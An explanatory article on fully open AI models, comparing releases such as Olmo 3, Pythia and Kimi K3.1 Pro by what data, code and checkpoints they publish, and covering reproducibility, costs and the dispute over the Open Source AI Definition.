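# Fully open AI models: releasing training data, code and checkpoints as well as weights

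## What "fully open" adds to open weights

A fully open AI model is one whose developer publishes the training data, the training code and usually copies of the model saved during training, along with the final weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. Most models that people call open are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but keep most of the rest private. Meta's Llama and Moonshot AI's Kimi are examples. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, are fully open.

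Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, but outsiders cannot see the text it learned from or repeat its training.

### How a language model is made

Developers first collect text by crawling web pages, extracting the words from scientific PDFs and gathering computer code. They then delete duplicates and low-quality pages, which leaves a pool of candidate text. The model trains on a mix drawn from this pool, in which developers may repeat some documents several times. So before training starts, they have two datasets, the pool and the mix, plus the code that produced them.

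Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. A program feeds the mix to the model as tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning. The program also needs settings, such as how large each adjustment should be and how much text to process at once. It logs the prediction error during training and periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights.

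Several shorter stages follow pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them for Ai2's model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights). After pretraining the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, Ai2 trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage known as midtraining, and then on another 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents. This produced a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turned it into an assistant. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised on problems, many with answers a program can check, and earned a reward for good ones (reinforcement learning). Each stage had its own dataset, code, settings and checkpoints. A fully open release should also include the evaluation code,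 which contains the prompts and scoring rules for the tests, because the same model can score quite differently under different prompts.

### Parts and permissions

The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), sorts models by access to three components: the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing data and training. The developer of a closed model publishes none of these, and people can use ChatGPT or Claude only through a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, released with the models in November 2025, defines a fully open model as one whose training data, code and weights are all public. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, but this definition doesn't require them. The Open Source Initiative's own category, "open source AI", accepts a detailed description of the training data in place of the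 data itself, and the dispute over that term is about this substitution.

How much a developer releases is separate from what the licence permits. A developer could publish every part and forbid commercial use, or publish the weights alone on terms that allow almost anything. One release can also carry several licences, as with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, puts the weights and the accompanying code repository under a licence that Moonshot wrote. In a third-party inventory of the release, also titled *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis also found six engineering repositories under MIT or Apache-2.0, two standard licences with few conditions.

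The restrictive part of the K3 licence applies to companies that sell access to hosted models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the clause, which requires such a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million US dollars over any 12 consecutive months. This matters a great deal to cloud providers, but it does not affect what researchers can find out about how K3 was made, which is what the label "fully open" describes.

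### Olmo 3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, item by item

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which announced it on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to this model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so a fair inventory also has to count what Moonshot published with K3.

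| Part | Olmo 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, including its base, K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, at 7 and 32 billion parameters | Yes, at 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Pretraining data | The 6-trillion-token mix and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it | Not released; Moonshot describes how it collected K3's data |
| Midtraining and long-document data | Both mixes, with pools of 2 trillion and 640 billion tokens | Not released |
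| Post-training data | Example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning problems | Not released |
| Data-processing code | Processing, deduplication and mixing recipes | None listed |
| Training code | For pretraining and post-training | Parts of the infrastructure |
| Intermediate checkpoints | All of them | None listed, though K3 itself is public |
| Training logs | For the base models and their main variants | None listed |
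| Evaluation code | A test suite and a tool for finding leaked test questions | Test settings in footnotes; several tests are internal |

"None listed" means that neither Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* nor The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists the item among what Moonshot published with K3. This does not establish that Moonshot withheld it. For K3.1 Pro, Maier (2026) found no information about training data or computing power in the launch post, according to the commentary *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

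Moonshot released infrastructure as well as K3's weights, including fast code for the attention mechanism, a library that spreads the model's work across many chips, and a system of isolated virtual machines in which the model practised tasks. Other laboratories can use all of these training tools, but they cannot recreate K3 without the training text and recipes. Neurohive concludes that nobody could reproduce the pipeline from scratch.

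### What an outsider can do with the other parts

With only the weights, a researcher can test a model's behaviour, retrain it on new examples and study its internal activity. The training data, code and checkpoints mostly help researchers work out why the model turned out as it did.

When a model gives an odd answer, a researcher with access to the training data can search for the text it might have come from. Ai2 built a search engine for this, infini-gram, and Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center used it with Olmo 3 to investigate how models reason about drug names. Another group, at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, used Olmo's data to test whether a model's supposed knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. A match in the data only suggests a source,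 since the passage may be one of thousands that pushed the weights the same way. Finding no match can be more informative, because if a drug never appears in the corpus, the model did not memorise its answer from there.

The same search can catch leaked test answers. A model trained on a benchmark's questions will score well without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and this is hard to distinguish from real ability using the weights alone. Ettinger and colleagues describe how this affected reinforcement learning research, where experiments had used open-weight models with undisclosed training data. When that data contained the test, rewards unrelated to correctness could raise scores as much as true rewards did, and researchers could easily have mistaken the gain for a better training method. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, with practice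 problems it had checked against the earlier training text.

Checking the training data for exact copies of benchmark questions is not enough. Ai2 reports that Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased questions can also inflate apparent progress. Ai2 does not give the size of the effect.

Checkpoints let researchers follow an ability as it develops. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, an earlier model in the family. The researchers knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. The first checkpoint came after 1 billion tokens of training and the last after about 4 trillion, with each taken after roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before. Six of the ten therefore fall within about the first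 100 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the run. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared how well the model's internal activity predicts activity in the left and right halves of the human brain. A difference between the two sides emerged along with the model's formal linguistic competence, which is roughly its command of grammar. The researchers also ran checks on two models from Pythia, another family with public checkpoints.

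A study like this shows that two things arise together, but showing that one causes the other requires changing the training and observing the result. The Open Source Initiative describes an experiment on Olmo in which researchers added new information to the training data and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it. The full dataset matters as much as the checkpoints here, because if the researchers had continued training on other text, they could not have told whether the model forgot the new facts in the ordinary course of training or because the surrounding text had changed.

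Few outsiders can afford to repeat a whole run. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Ai2 published a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining mix. The computation needed for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on that sample takes about 0.6 percent of the computation used to pretrain the large model. A university group could train that smaller model twice, with and without some ingredient of the mix. It could also start from a late checkpoint, as Ai2 did when it resumed the large model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. Ai2 reports that this added more than 20 points on one test of instruction following.

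### Moonshot's claim about hacking data

Moonshot ran a with-and-without experiment of its own on K3.1 Pro. It published the result but not the materials for checking it.

As post-training scaled up, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier, Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks among the reinforcement-learning problems. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without this material on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts,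 and the released version solved 81.0 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the older K3 scored 33.3 percent. The new training therefore raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by roughly a sixth.

Outsiders can check the 81 percent figure, at least approximately, by writing tests similar to the internal one behind it. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, jointly assessed the older K3, and Neurohive reports that K3 failed to execute arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks.

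Outsiders cannot check the 90.5 percent figure, because Moonshot did not release that version. They also cannot inspect the removal to see what Moonshot counted as security-related, how much of that material it missed, or whether K3's original pretraining text contained similar material. Maier's account of the removal does not mention pretraining. If the data were public, a researcher could search it and answer most of these questions directly.

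Publishing a dataset does not prove that the model was trained on it. With the code and checkpoints, a sceptic can test the developer's claim by starting from one checkpoint, training on the published text for a while and seeing whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint.

### Misuse and safety research

Constantin notes that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and safety researchers have warned that the safeguards on such models lag behind those on closed ones. Releasing the weights already creates both problems, so the question about full openness is only how much more harm someone can do with the data and code as well.

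There are reasons to think that full openness adds some risk beyond that of open weights. If Moonshot published the security material it removed, anyone could train the released model on it, and Moonshot's own figures suggest the material is useful. Training code and recipes raise a different concern, because a malicious group with the full recipe can build new models instead of only adapting the released one. It can leave out safety training from the start and avoid many of the developer's mistakes.

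Against this, the weights already contain the finished skill, and they are the expensive part. A group that wants help with hacking can download K3.1 Pro as it is. It has little use for six trillion tokens of mostly public text, and building a model of Olmo's size would cost it millions of dollars for something much weaker than what it could have for free. The worry about removed material is also smaller than it looks. Full openness means publishing the text a model trained on, so a developer that filters out dangerous material beforehand has no obligation to publish what it threw away. (Ai2 does release its source pools as well as its mixes, so the point depends on where in the process the filtering happens.)

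The second case seems stronger for most of a training corpus, and weaker for small, concentrated collections of hazardous material. This is an inference from how the parts work. Moonshot's 9.5 points measure the material's effect on a model trained at a well-equipped company, not how much publishing it would help an attacker.

Ai2 argues that independent researchers need data, code and checkpoints to test developers' safety claims, and cites work on demographic bias in clinical uses of Olmo. Ai2 has an interest in this conclusion, and it cites the studies without giving numerical results. Moonshot's experiment is arguably better evidence, although Moonshot was not making this argument. It found that a dangerous skill had emerged from broad training, located the sources and measured the effect of removing them. Each step required access to the training data. Outsiders can do such work only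 on fully open models, though any developer's staff can do it on their own.

Maier suggests that other developers could report the same with-and-without comparison, and a company could show its data to an auditor in confidence. Either would partly substitute for full openness by giving outsiders some evidence about the most capable models, which fully open models cannot do for now. Ettinger and colleagues compare their best model with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from Alibaba. Theirs scores higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9) and lower on a coding test (83.3 against 90.2), a good result for a model trained on about a sixth as much text. But K3.1 Pro has nearly 90 times as many parameters, and by Moonshot's figures it comes within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Its hacking skill grew with the scale of post-training, and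 an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model could easily miss such an effect.

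## Fully open models and the cases that test the label

Developers have published language models together with their training data since early 2021, when EleutherAI, an AI research group, released GPT-Neo. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* calls GPT-Neo the first large language model whose creators had made the training data public. The model was trained on the Pile, a collection of English text from 22 sources. Other groups soon released data too, including the developers of BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022.

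### From Pythia to the first OLMo

These early models came with their data but were still not good experiments. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) studies how models change as they train and as they get bigger. No earlier family offered more than 30 checkpoints for all its sizes, so EleutherAI trained its own models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. It published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, plus a script that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at any training step. Models of different sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers also kept the design consistent across sizes, even where they expected this to reduce performance.

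They then used this control to study gender bias. Starting from late checkpoints, they repeated the last 7 percent and the last 21 percent of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a bias measure, which links at least part of the bias to the training text.

Meanwhile, commercial developers were disclosing less. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) scored 14 earlier models on disclosure of seven items, such as training code, checkpoints and the order of the data. GPT-J and BLOOM had all seven. Llama 2 had one, its training settings, and Mistral had none. The LLM360 project, a collaboration between the company Petuum, the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and several American universities, responded by releasing two models of 6.7 billion parameters: Amber for English, and CrystalCoder for English and code. Amber came with 360 checkpoints and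 its training text in 360 matching chunks, so researchers can see which text the model was trained on just before each checkpoint. CrystalCoder came with 143 checkpoints. *LLM360 K2* (2025) extended the approach to a model of 65 billion parameters.

Ai2 released the first OLMo, a fully open model, in February 2024. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes four variants at 7 billion parameters and one model at 1 billion, with hundreds of checkpoints, training logs, evaluation code and Dolma, a corpus of about 2.7 trillion tokens. Across eight common-sense tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.3, close to the 70.5 of Llama 2, a commercial open-weight model of the same size released seven months earlier. The closest Pythia model averaged 63.0.

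### Three releases from late 2026

Ai2's Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, applies Pythia's idea to newer models. *Introducing Olmicro* points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Olmicro has five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's test suite after training on 5.27 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, a slightly larger model from Hugging Face, averages 56.7 after 11.2 trillion.

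Instella-MoE, from September 2026, is closer to a finished product. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights on any one token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six checkpoints, one from the end of each training stage. Researchers can compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, for example, but six checkpoints are far too few to follow an ability as it develops during pretraining.

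Apertus is a public project led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss supercomputing centre. The first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. Version 1.5, from October 2026, adds images and audio and comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list five parts of full openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values (a published charter of the principles that guide the model's behaviour). Ai2's definition, which the cases below use, requires only the data, code and weights.

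### When the data disappears

Pythia met that definition in April 2023. But its training dataset, the Pile, included Books3, about 191,000 copyrighted books taken from a pirate website. A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline that July, according to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*, but copies had already spread. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* reports that the full Pile also went offline under pressure from rightsholders.

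Parts of the Pile are still easy to get. EleutherAI's official Hugging Face page, *pile*, has a loading script and a description but none of the text. In *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*, the Hugging Face user monology posted a copy without the subsets that might infringe copyright, including Books3. The University of Washington keeps the Pile on its research computers, Hyak. Hyak's *The Pile* lists a deployment from October 2023 and a separate copy without copyrighted material from September 2025.

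Pythia was fully open on release but, on a strict reading, no longer is, even though EleutherAI held nothing back, so the label needs a date. A search of the reduced copy of the training data can still find the likely source of an answer, but finding nothing now means little, because the passage may have been in one of the missing books. Retraining Pythia on the reduced copy produces a different model. EleutherAI's successor dataset, the Common Pile, doesn't help because Pythia never trained on it.

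### Source lists and missing pieces

A developer can also publish instructions for obtaining the data instead of the data itself. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues list downloadable datasets with their exact versions and licences, and release the datasets they made themselves. The Instella-MoE report describes the mixtures of open corpora used in each training stage.

How well this works depends on how exact the directions are. Meta disclosed the mix of sources behind the original LLaMA but not its processing code. Others rebuilt the data from that description, but Liu, Qiao and colleagues note that models trained on the rebuilt version did not fully match LLaMA's scores. A list of fixed dataset versions, with the processing code, is nearly equivalent to releasing the files, so Apertus still counts as fully open, and Instella-MoE probably does too. But both could lose part of their training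 data if even one outside host took down a dataset, as happened with Pythia.

Nvidia releases more than the weights of its Nemotron models, but not enough to make them fully open. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model and lists several new datasets, including 173 billion tokens of code and a post-training collection. It also lists four checkpoints, none from partway through pretraining. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, who helped build OLMo, says Nvidia releases "a good amount, but not all of the data".

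Other developers rely heavily on the Nemotron data. It supplies much of the training text for Soofi S, a German and English model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that all the training text is open except one commercially licensed corpus, Genios, and the developers do not claim that the model is more open than that. Soofi S is not fully open by Ai2's definition either, although it comes much closer than Nemotron. A threshold of, say, 99 percent of tokens would not show whether a researcher needs the missing text. For example, someone tracing where the model learned a fact about a German company might need the Genios corpus.

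Published data can also carry conditions. A Nemotron dataset, for example, is available for inspection, but *EngGPT2* (2026) warns that anyone who distributes a model trained on it takes on licence terms from Qwen and DeepSeek, whose models generated part of the text.

### A gate, and a recipe with no model

No part of the Apertus 1.5 release is missing, so the model is fully open even though its official download page is gated. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights, and the page records that they did. Xu and colleagues say the gate also lets them reach deployers with updates. The gate ends anonymous downloading from that page but probably restricts little else, since the weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which appears to allow anyone who has them to post them elsewhere without a gate.

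The opposite case comes from research on model design. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares the Transformer, the standard design, with three alternatives that need less computation, using 64 models trained at Meta on text from a public Nvidia dataset. The recipes, code and results for all 64 are public, but the weights are public only for the 16 Transformers. Outsiders can run the other 48 only by rebuilding them.

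Those 48 are not fully open models, because their weights are not available to download. This makes the work harder to check. One main finding is that the alternative designs cannot reliably retrieve a fact from a passage of only 500 tokens, even when they match a Transformer on ordinary tests. A sceptic could test that in an afternoon with the weights, but without them would first have to train a model, which costs roughly $100,000 for one of the larger ones.

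### Inspecting, rerunning and getting the same model

People call fully open models "reproducible", which covers three claims: outsiders can inspect the data, they can rerun the training, and rerunning it would give the same model.

There is strong evidence that fully open releases let researchers inspect training data. Researchers already search Olmo's training text for the sources of its answers, and both Pythia and the first OLMo came with enough material to reconstruct each training batch in order.

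The main obstacle to running the training again is money. The figures below come from the developers, except Amber's training time, which is calculated from its token count and reported training speed.

| Run | Hardware and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Olmicro, 275 million parameters (pretraining only) | 8 Nvidia B300 chips, about a day | About 190 |
| Olmicro, 2.7 billion (pretraining only) | 128 B300 chips, about a week | About 21,500 |
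| One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models | Nvidia H200 chips | About 40,000 |
| Amber, 6.7 billion | 224 Nvidia A100 chips, about 25 days | About 134,000 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, about 56 days | About 1.4 million |

The chips differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide to cost. Still, a university group with one modern server could repeat the smallest Olmicro run, while very few groups could repeat Olmo 3.

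Whether the rerun gives the same model depends on how "the same" is defined. Groeneveld and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on two clusters, one with AMD chips and the other with Nvidia, and shuffled the data identically. After 2 trillion tokens, the two versions had "nearly identical performance" on their tests, despite small differences in batch size. This is good evidence that a careful rerun reproduces the average scores, although the team that wrote the code did both runs.

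A matching average score is not evidence that two models have identical weights. Nobody should expect identical weights, because different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders, each order rounds slightly differently, and the discrepancies build up over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Two models with the same average can also get different questions right.

Other results suggest that a complete recipe fixes average performance within a narrow range. Marin, a nonprofit-funded project that develops its models in public, forecasts the final prediction error of its runs before they finish. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a run with 129 billion parameters came within 1 percent of its forecast. Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. Performance can vary much more when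 the recipe is incomplete. Allen-Zhu's standard 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, a gap that Allen-Zhu attributes to tuning.

There is less evidence on how much two identical runs of a large model differ by chance. Allen-Zhu tried different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) instead of repeating runs with new random seeds, because each large run cost so much. If removing one ingredient from the data changes a score by a point, chance alone might account for it. For now, the affordable way to measure this variation is with small models, and the smaller Olmicro sizes are well suited to it.

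### How far behind

Xu and colleagues write that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". The most useful recent estimate comes from Marin, whose *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts its Snowball model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball, released on 29 October 2026, has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active. It statistically tied with GPT-OSS on Marin's tests, with an average rank of 8.13 against 8.93, where lower is better and only a gap of more than 4 would be significant. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, about 14 months before Snowball, which fits the upper end of the estimate.

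This is a developer's assessment of its own model, though Marin published the test policy so that others can check it. The assessment also holds size constant, and the strongest open-weight models are much bigger than Snowball.

The performance gap between fully open and open-weight models can disappear among small models. After post-training, Instella-MoE averages 73.2 on tests chosen by its developers, against 69.7 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-4B. The two have roughly the same number of active parameters, but Instella-MoE has about four times as many parameters in total, so it needs far more memory.

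Marin's next model will be a test at larger scale. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and is about eight times the size of Snowball. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. It still needs post-training. Feuer thinks open projects have the most trouble with this stage because there is little good public data for reinforcement learning and the public tools are immature. Newer commercial laboratories avoid these problems by buying private datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams.

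### Money, staff and legal exposure

Marin's 535-billion-parameter run depended on donated computing power, which Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits to the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Ai2 has $77 million from Nvidia and $75 million from the US National Science Foundation. Two of the main fully open projects therefore rely on support from Nvidia or its chief executive.

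The price of a final run also understates what a model costs to develop. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work accounts for 82 percent of a training effort in some cases. If that share held for Olmo 3, whose final run cost $2.75 million, developing the model would have cost about $15 million in total. Ai2 uses the figure to argue that sharing exploratory work saves other laboratories from repeating it.

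The gap in staff numbers is just as large. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that large model releases typically have hundreds of authors, while one person kept Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter run going on most days. By September 2026 Marin had ten full-time employees, up from one a year earlier.

Shortages of money and staff would hold back a small nonprofit whatever it published, but the legal problem comes from openness itself. A developer that publishes its training text lets rightsholders see what is in it, and Open Future describes the pirated books in the Pile as a liability for the developers who used them. Apertus deals with this by leaving out restrictively licensed material and honouring website owners' opt-outs, even for pages that crawlers had collected earlier. That is safer but leaves less text to learn from, and it is hard to tell how much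 this reduces the model's capability. Data bought under licence poses a similar problem because the developer can train on it but often cannot pass it on, as was the case with Soofi S and Genios.

Nvidia can afford the chips and the engineers but still releases only part of its data, which suggests that money alone would not remove these obstacles. It may also have commercial reasons for withholding the rest.

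### Ai2 and training from scratch

In June 2026, people publicly discussed whether Ai2 would stop training Olmo from scratch. This matters for the "fully open" label because a model that starts from another company's weights inherits pretraining that outsiders may not be able to see. A month earlier, Iz Beltagy, who leads research on the Olmo team, had listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's planned areas of work. In the same announcement, Ai2 said that with its new computing cluster it would prioritize effective use and sharing over raw scale.

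Olmicro is the clearest evidence since then. Ai2 pretrained all five models itself, so it had not given up training from scratch by late November. But the largest has less than a tenth of the parameters of the biggest Olmo 3, and the other three releases Ai2 planned for the same week cover research agents, web navigation and a multimodal model. It is still unclear whether Ai2 will pretrain another model of 32 billion parameters or more.

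## The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over training data

Developers such as Ai2 call their own releases "fully open". "Open source" had an established meaning in software, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained since 1998. In October 2024 the OSI's board approved a counterpart for AI, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) 1.0. More than 100 people from 27 countries helped draft it, according to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

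### What version 1.0 requires

The OSAID starts from four freedoms that the free software movement wrote for programs. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the Open Source Initiative also requires the "preferred form" for modification. For ordinary software this is the source code, because a programmer who wants to change a program edits the source and not the compiled file. For a machine-learning system, the preferred form has three elements:

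- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system.
- **Parameters:** the weights, on terms that OSI approves.

The data information must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and where to get it. Checkpoints are only an example of what the parameters might include, so a developer can leave them out.

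The Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* and gives the developer a different duty for each.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare, such as Wikipedia text | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect while it stays online, such as most web pages | Disclose it and explain where to get it |
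| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee, such as a commercial news archive | Disclose it and explain where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for an explainable reason, such as patient records | Describe it in enough detail for others to build a dataset with the same structure |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) FAQ requires developers to share open data, but the definition requires only descriptions and listings. OSI's other summaries also differ. Its January 2025 slides, OSPO Alliance's *20250117 OSPO OnRamp OSAID*, call for "the actual dataset, when allowed". In September 2026, OSI wrote that developers release either the training data or a detailed account of how they built it, but did not specify when the account is enough.

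This matters most for data that a developer owns. For example, a company might write a million practice problems for reinforcement learning and want to keep them from competitors. The FAQ would apparently require the company to publish them, since nothing prevents it from sharing, but the company could argue that a thorough description is enough under the definition itself.

### Open source but not fully open, and the reverse

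The licensed corpus Genios keeps Soofi S from being fully open, but it would probably count as obtainable data under the OSAID. The developers could therefore list it and explain where to buy access, and its absence from the release would not by itself stop Soofi S from being open source.

The OSAID also works better when a dataset disappears. Pythia arguably stopped being fully open when the Pile went offline, but a good description of the Pile still meets the OSAID's requirement for data information, which OSI included partly to guard against such losses.

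A model can also be fully open and fail the OSAID because its licence restricts what people can use it for. For example, the LLM360 researchers gave BLOOM full marks for disclosure, but its licence prohibits a list of uses.

In 2024, before OSI released the definition, its volunteers tested existing systems against it. Pythia, OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5 passed. The volunteers thought BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably pass with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both.

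The Open Source Initiative says these results are "not certifications of any kind", and it reviews legal documents, not individual AI systems, so nobody is responsible for deciding whether a particular description is detailed enough. Deciding would be difficult anyway, because the direct test is to build an equivalent system, and the OSAID does not define "substantially equivalent". The imperfect reconstruction of LLaMA's data does not show whether a release that met the OSAID's requirements would be enough, because Meta had withheld the processing code that the OSAID would require.

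### The argument for requiring the data

The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Open source requires the preferred form for modification.
2. For a trained model, that form includes the original training data.
3. A model released without its training data is therefore not open source.

OSI accepts that an open source AI system must be available in the preferred form for modifying it, a requirement that comes from OSI's own definition of open source software. The dispute is about whether that form includes the training data.

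Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, came close to voting on this question. It admits software to the main section of its archive only if it meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines. In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed a resolution, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), that would have applied these guidelines to AI. Under the proposal, a freely licensed model would not comply if its developer withheld the original training data or training program. Eight other developers seconded the proposal.

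Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May, before any vote, and told the Debian mailing list that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Zhou's view about the data had not changed, and a few days earlier Zhou had told the list that the proposal was mature and the potential alternatives were premature. Another developer, Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, dropped a rival text, also on 8 May, partly to avoid triggering a vote by accident. Debian did vote on AI in August 2026, but that resolution concerned contributors' use of generative AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*.

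Requiring the training data also creates practical problems. One participant on the Debian mailing list named the cost of hosting it as a main argument against Zhou's proposal. Volunteers around the world keep copies of Debian's archive, and Olmo 3's 6-trillion-token training mix would take up roughly 24 terabytes before compression, assuming about four bytes per token.

Licensing is harder to solve than storage. The LWN reader geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, pointed out that data can be available to everyone without carrying a free licence. The Debian developer Ian Jackson read the proposal as requiring the training data itself to qualify for Debian's main section. On that reading even Olmo 3 would probably fail, because it was trained on web pages whose authors never agreed to a free licence.

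In October 2024, the Free Software Foundation took a position similar to Zhou's, saying that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data and the scripts for processing it also respected users' freedoms. The same month, Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, argued that the OSAID erodes the meaning of "open source" because it requires too little disclosure of training data for the public to reproduce the work of building a system.

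### How people modify models

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the training data when they want to change a model. They can train the finished weights further on new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. In OSI's account of the drafting process, volunteer groups judged the code for training and data processing more useful for modifying a model than the data. The volunteers gave an informed opinion but did not measure what practitioners do.

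OSI's other argument is that developers can legally train on some data they can't legally release. EU copyright law, OSI notes, lets developers train on some copyrighted works but not redistribute them. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records without agreeing to have them published. If open source AI had to come with all its training data, OSI argues, it would be confined to a tiny niche while proprietary developers trained on everything else.

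Mozilla supported the OSAID as an improvement on current practice. Ayah Bdeir, who led its AI strategy, said that the data rule went further than "many proprietary or ostensibly Open Source models do today", and BigDATAwire (2024) reports that Bdeir seemed to accept it as a compromise. Arun Gupta of Intel, another supporter listed in the Open Source Initiative's *Endorser organizations*, welcomed the text as a first revision that the industry could build on.

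Critics can answer the point about practice with examples of changes that require the data. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and EleutherAI changed the pronouns in Pythia's. An outsider with only a description of the data could do neither. Further training on the weights might suppress the unwanted behaviour, but it would not show where the behaviour came from.

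So the preferred form depends on the change. Someone can teach a model legal vocabulary starting from the weights, but needs the training data from a bad source to remove what the model learned from it. Fewer people need that data in practice because retraining is expensive. Late checkpoints would lower the cost, but the OSAID does not require their release.

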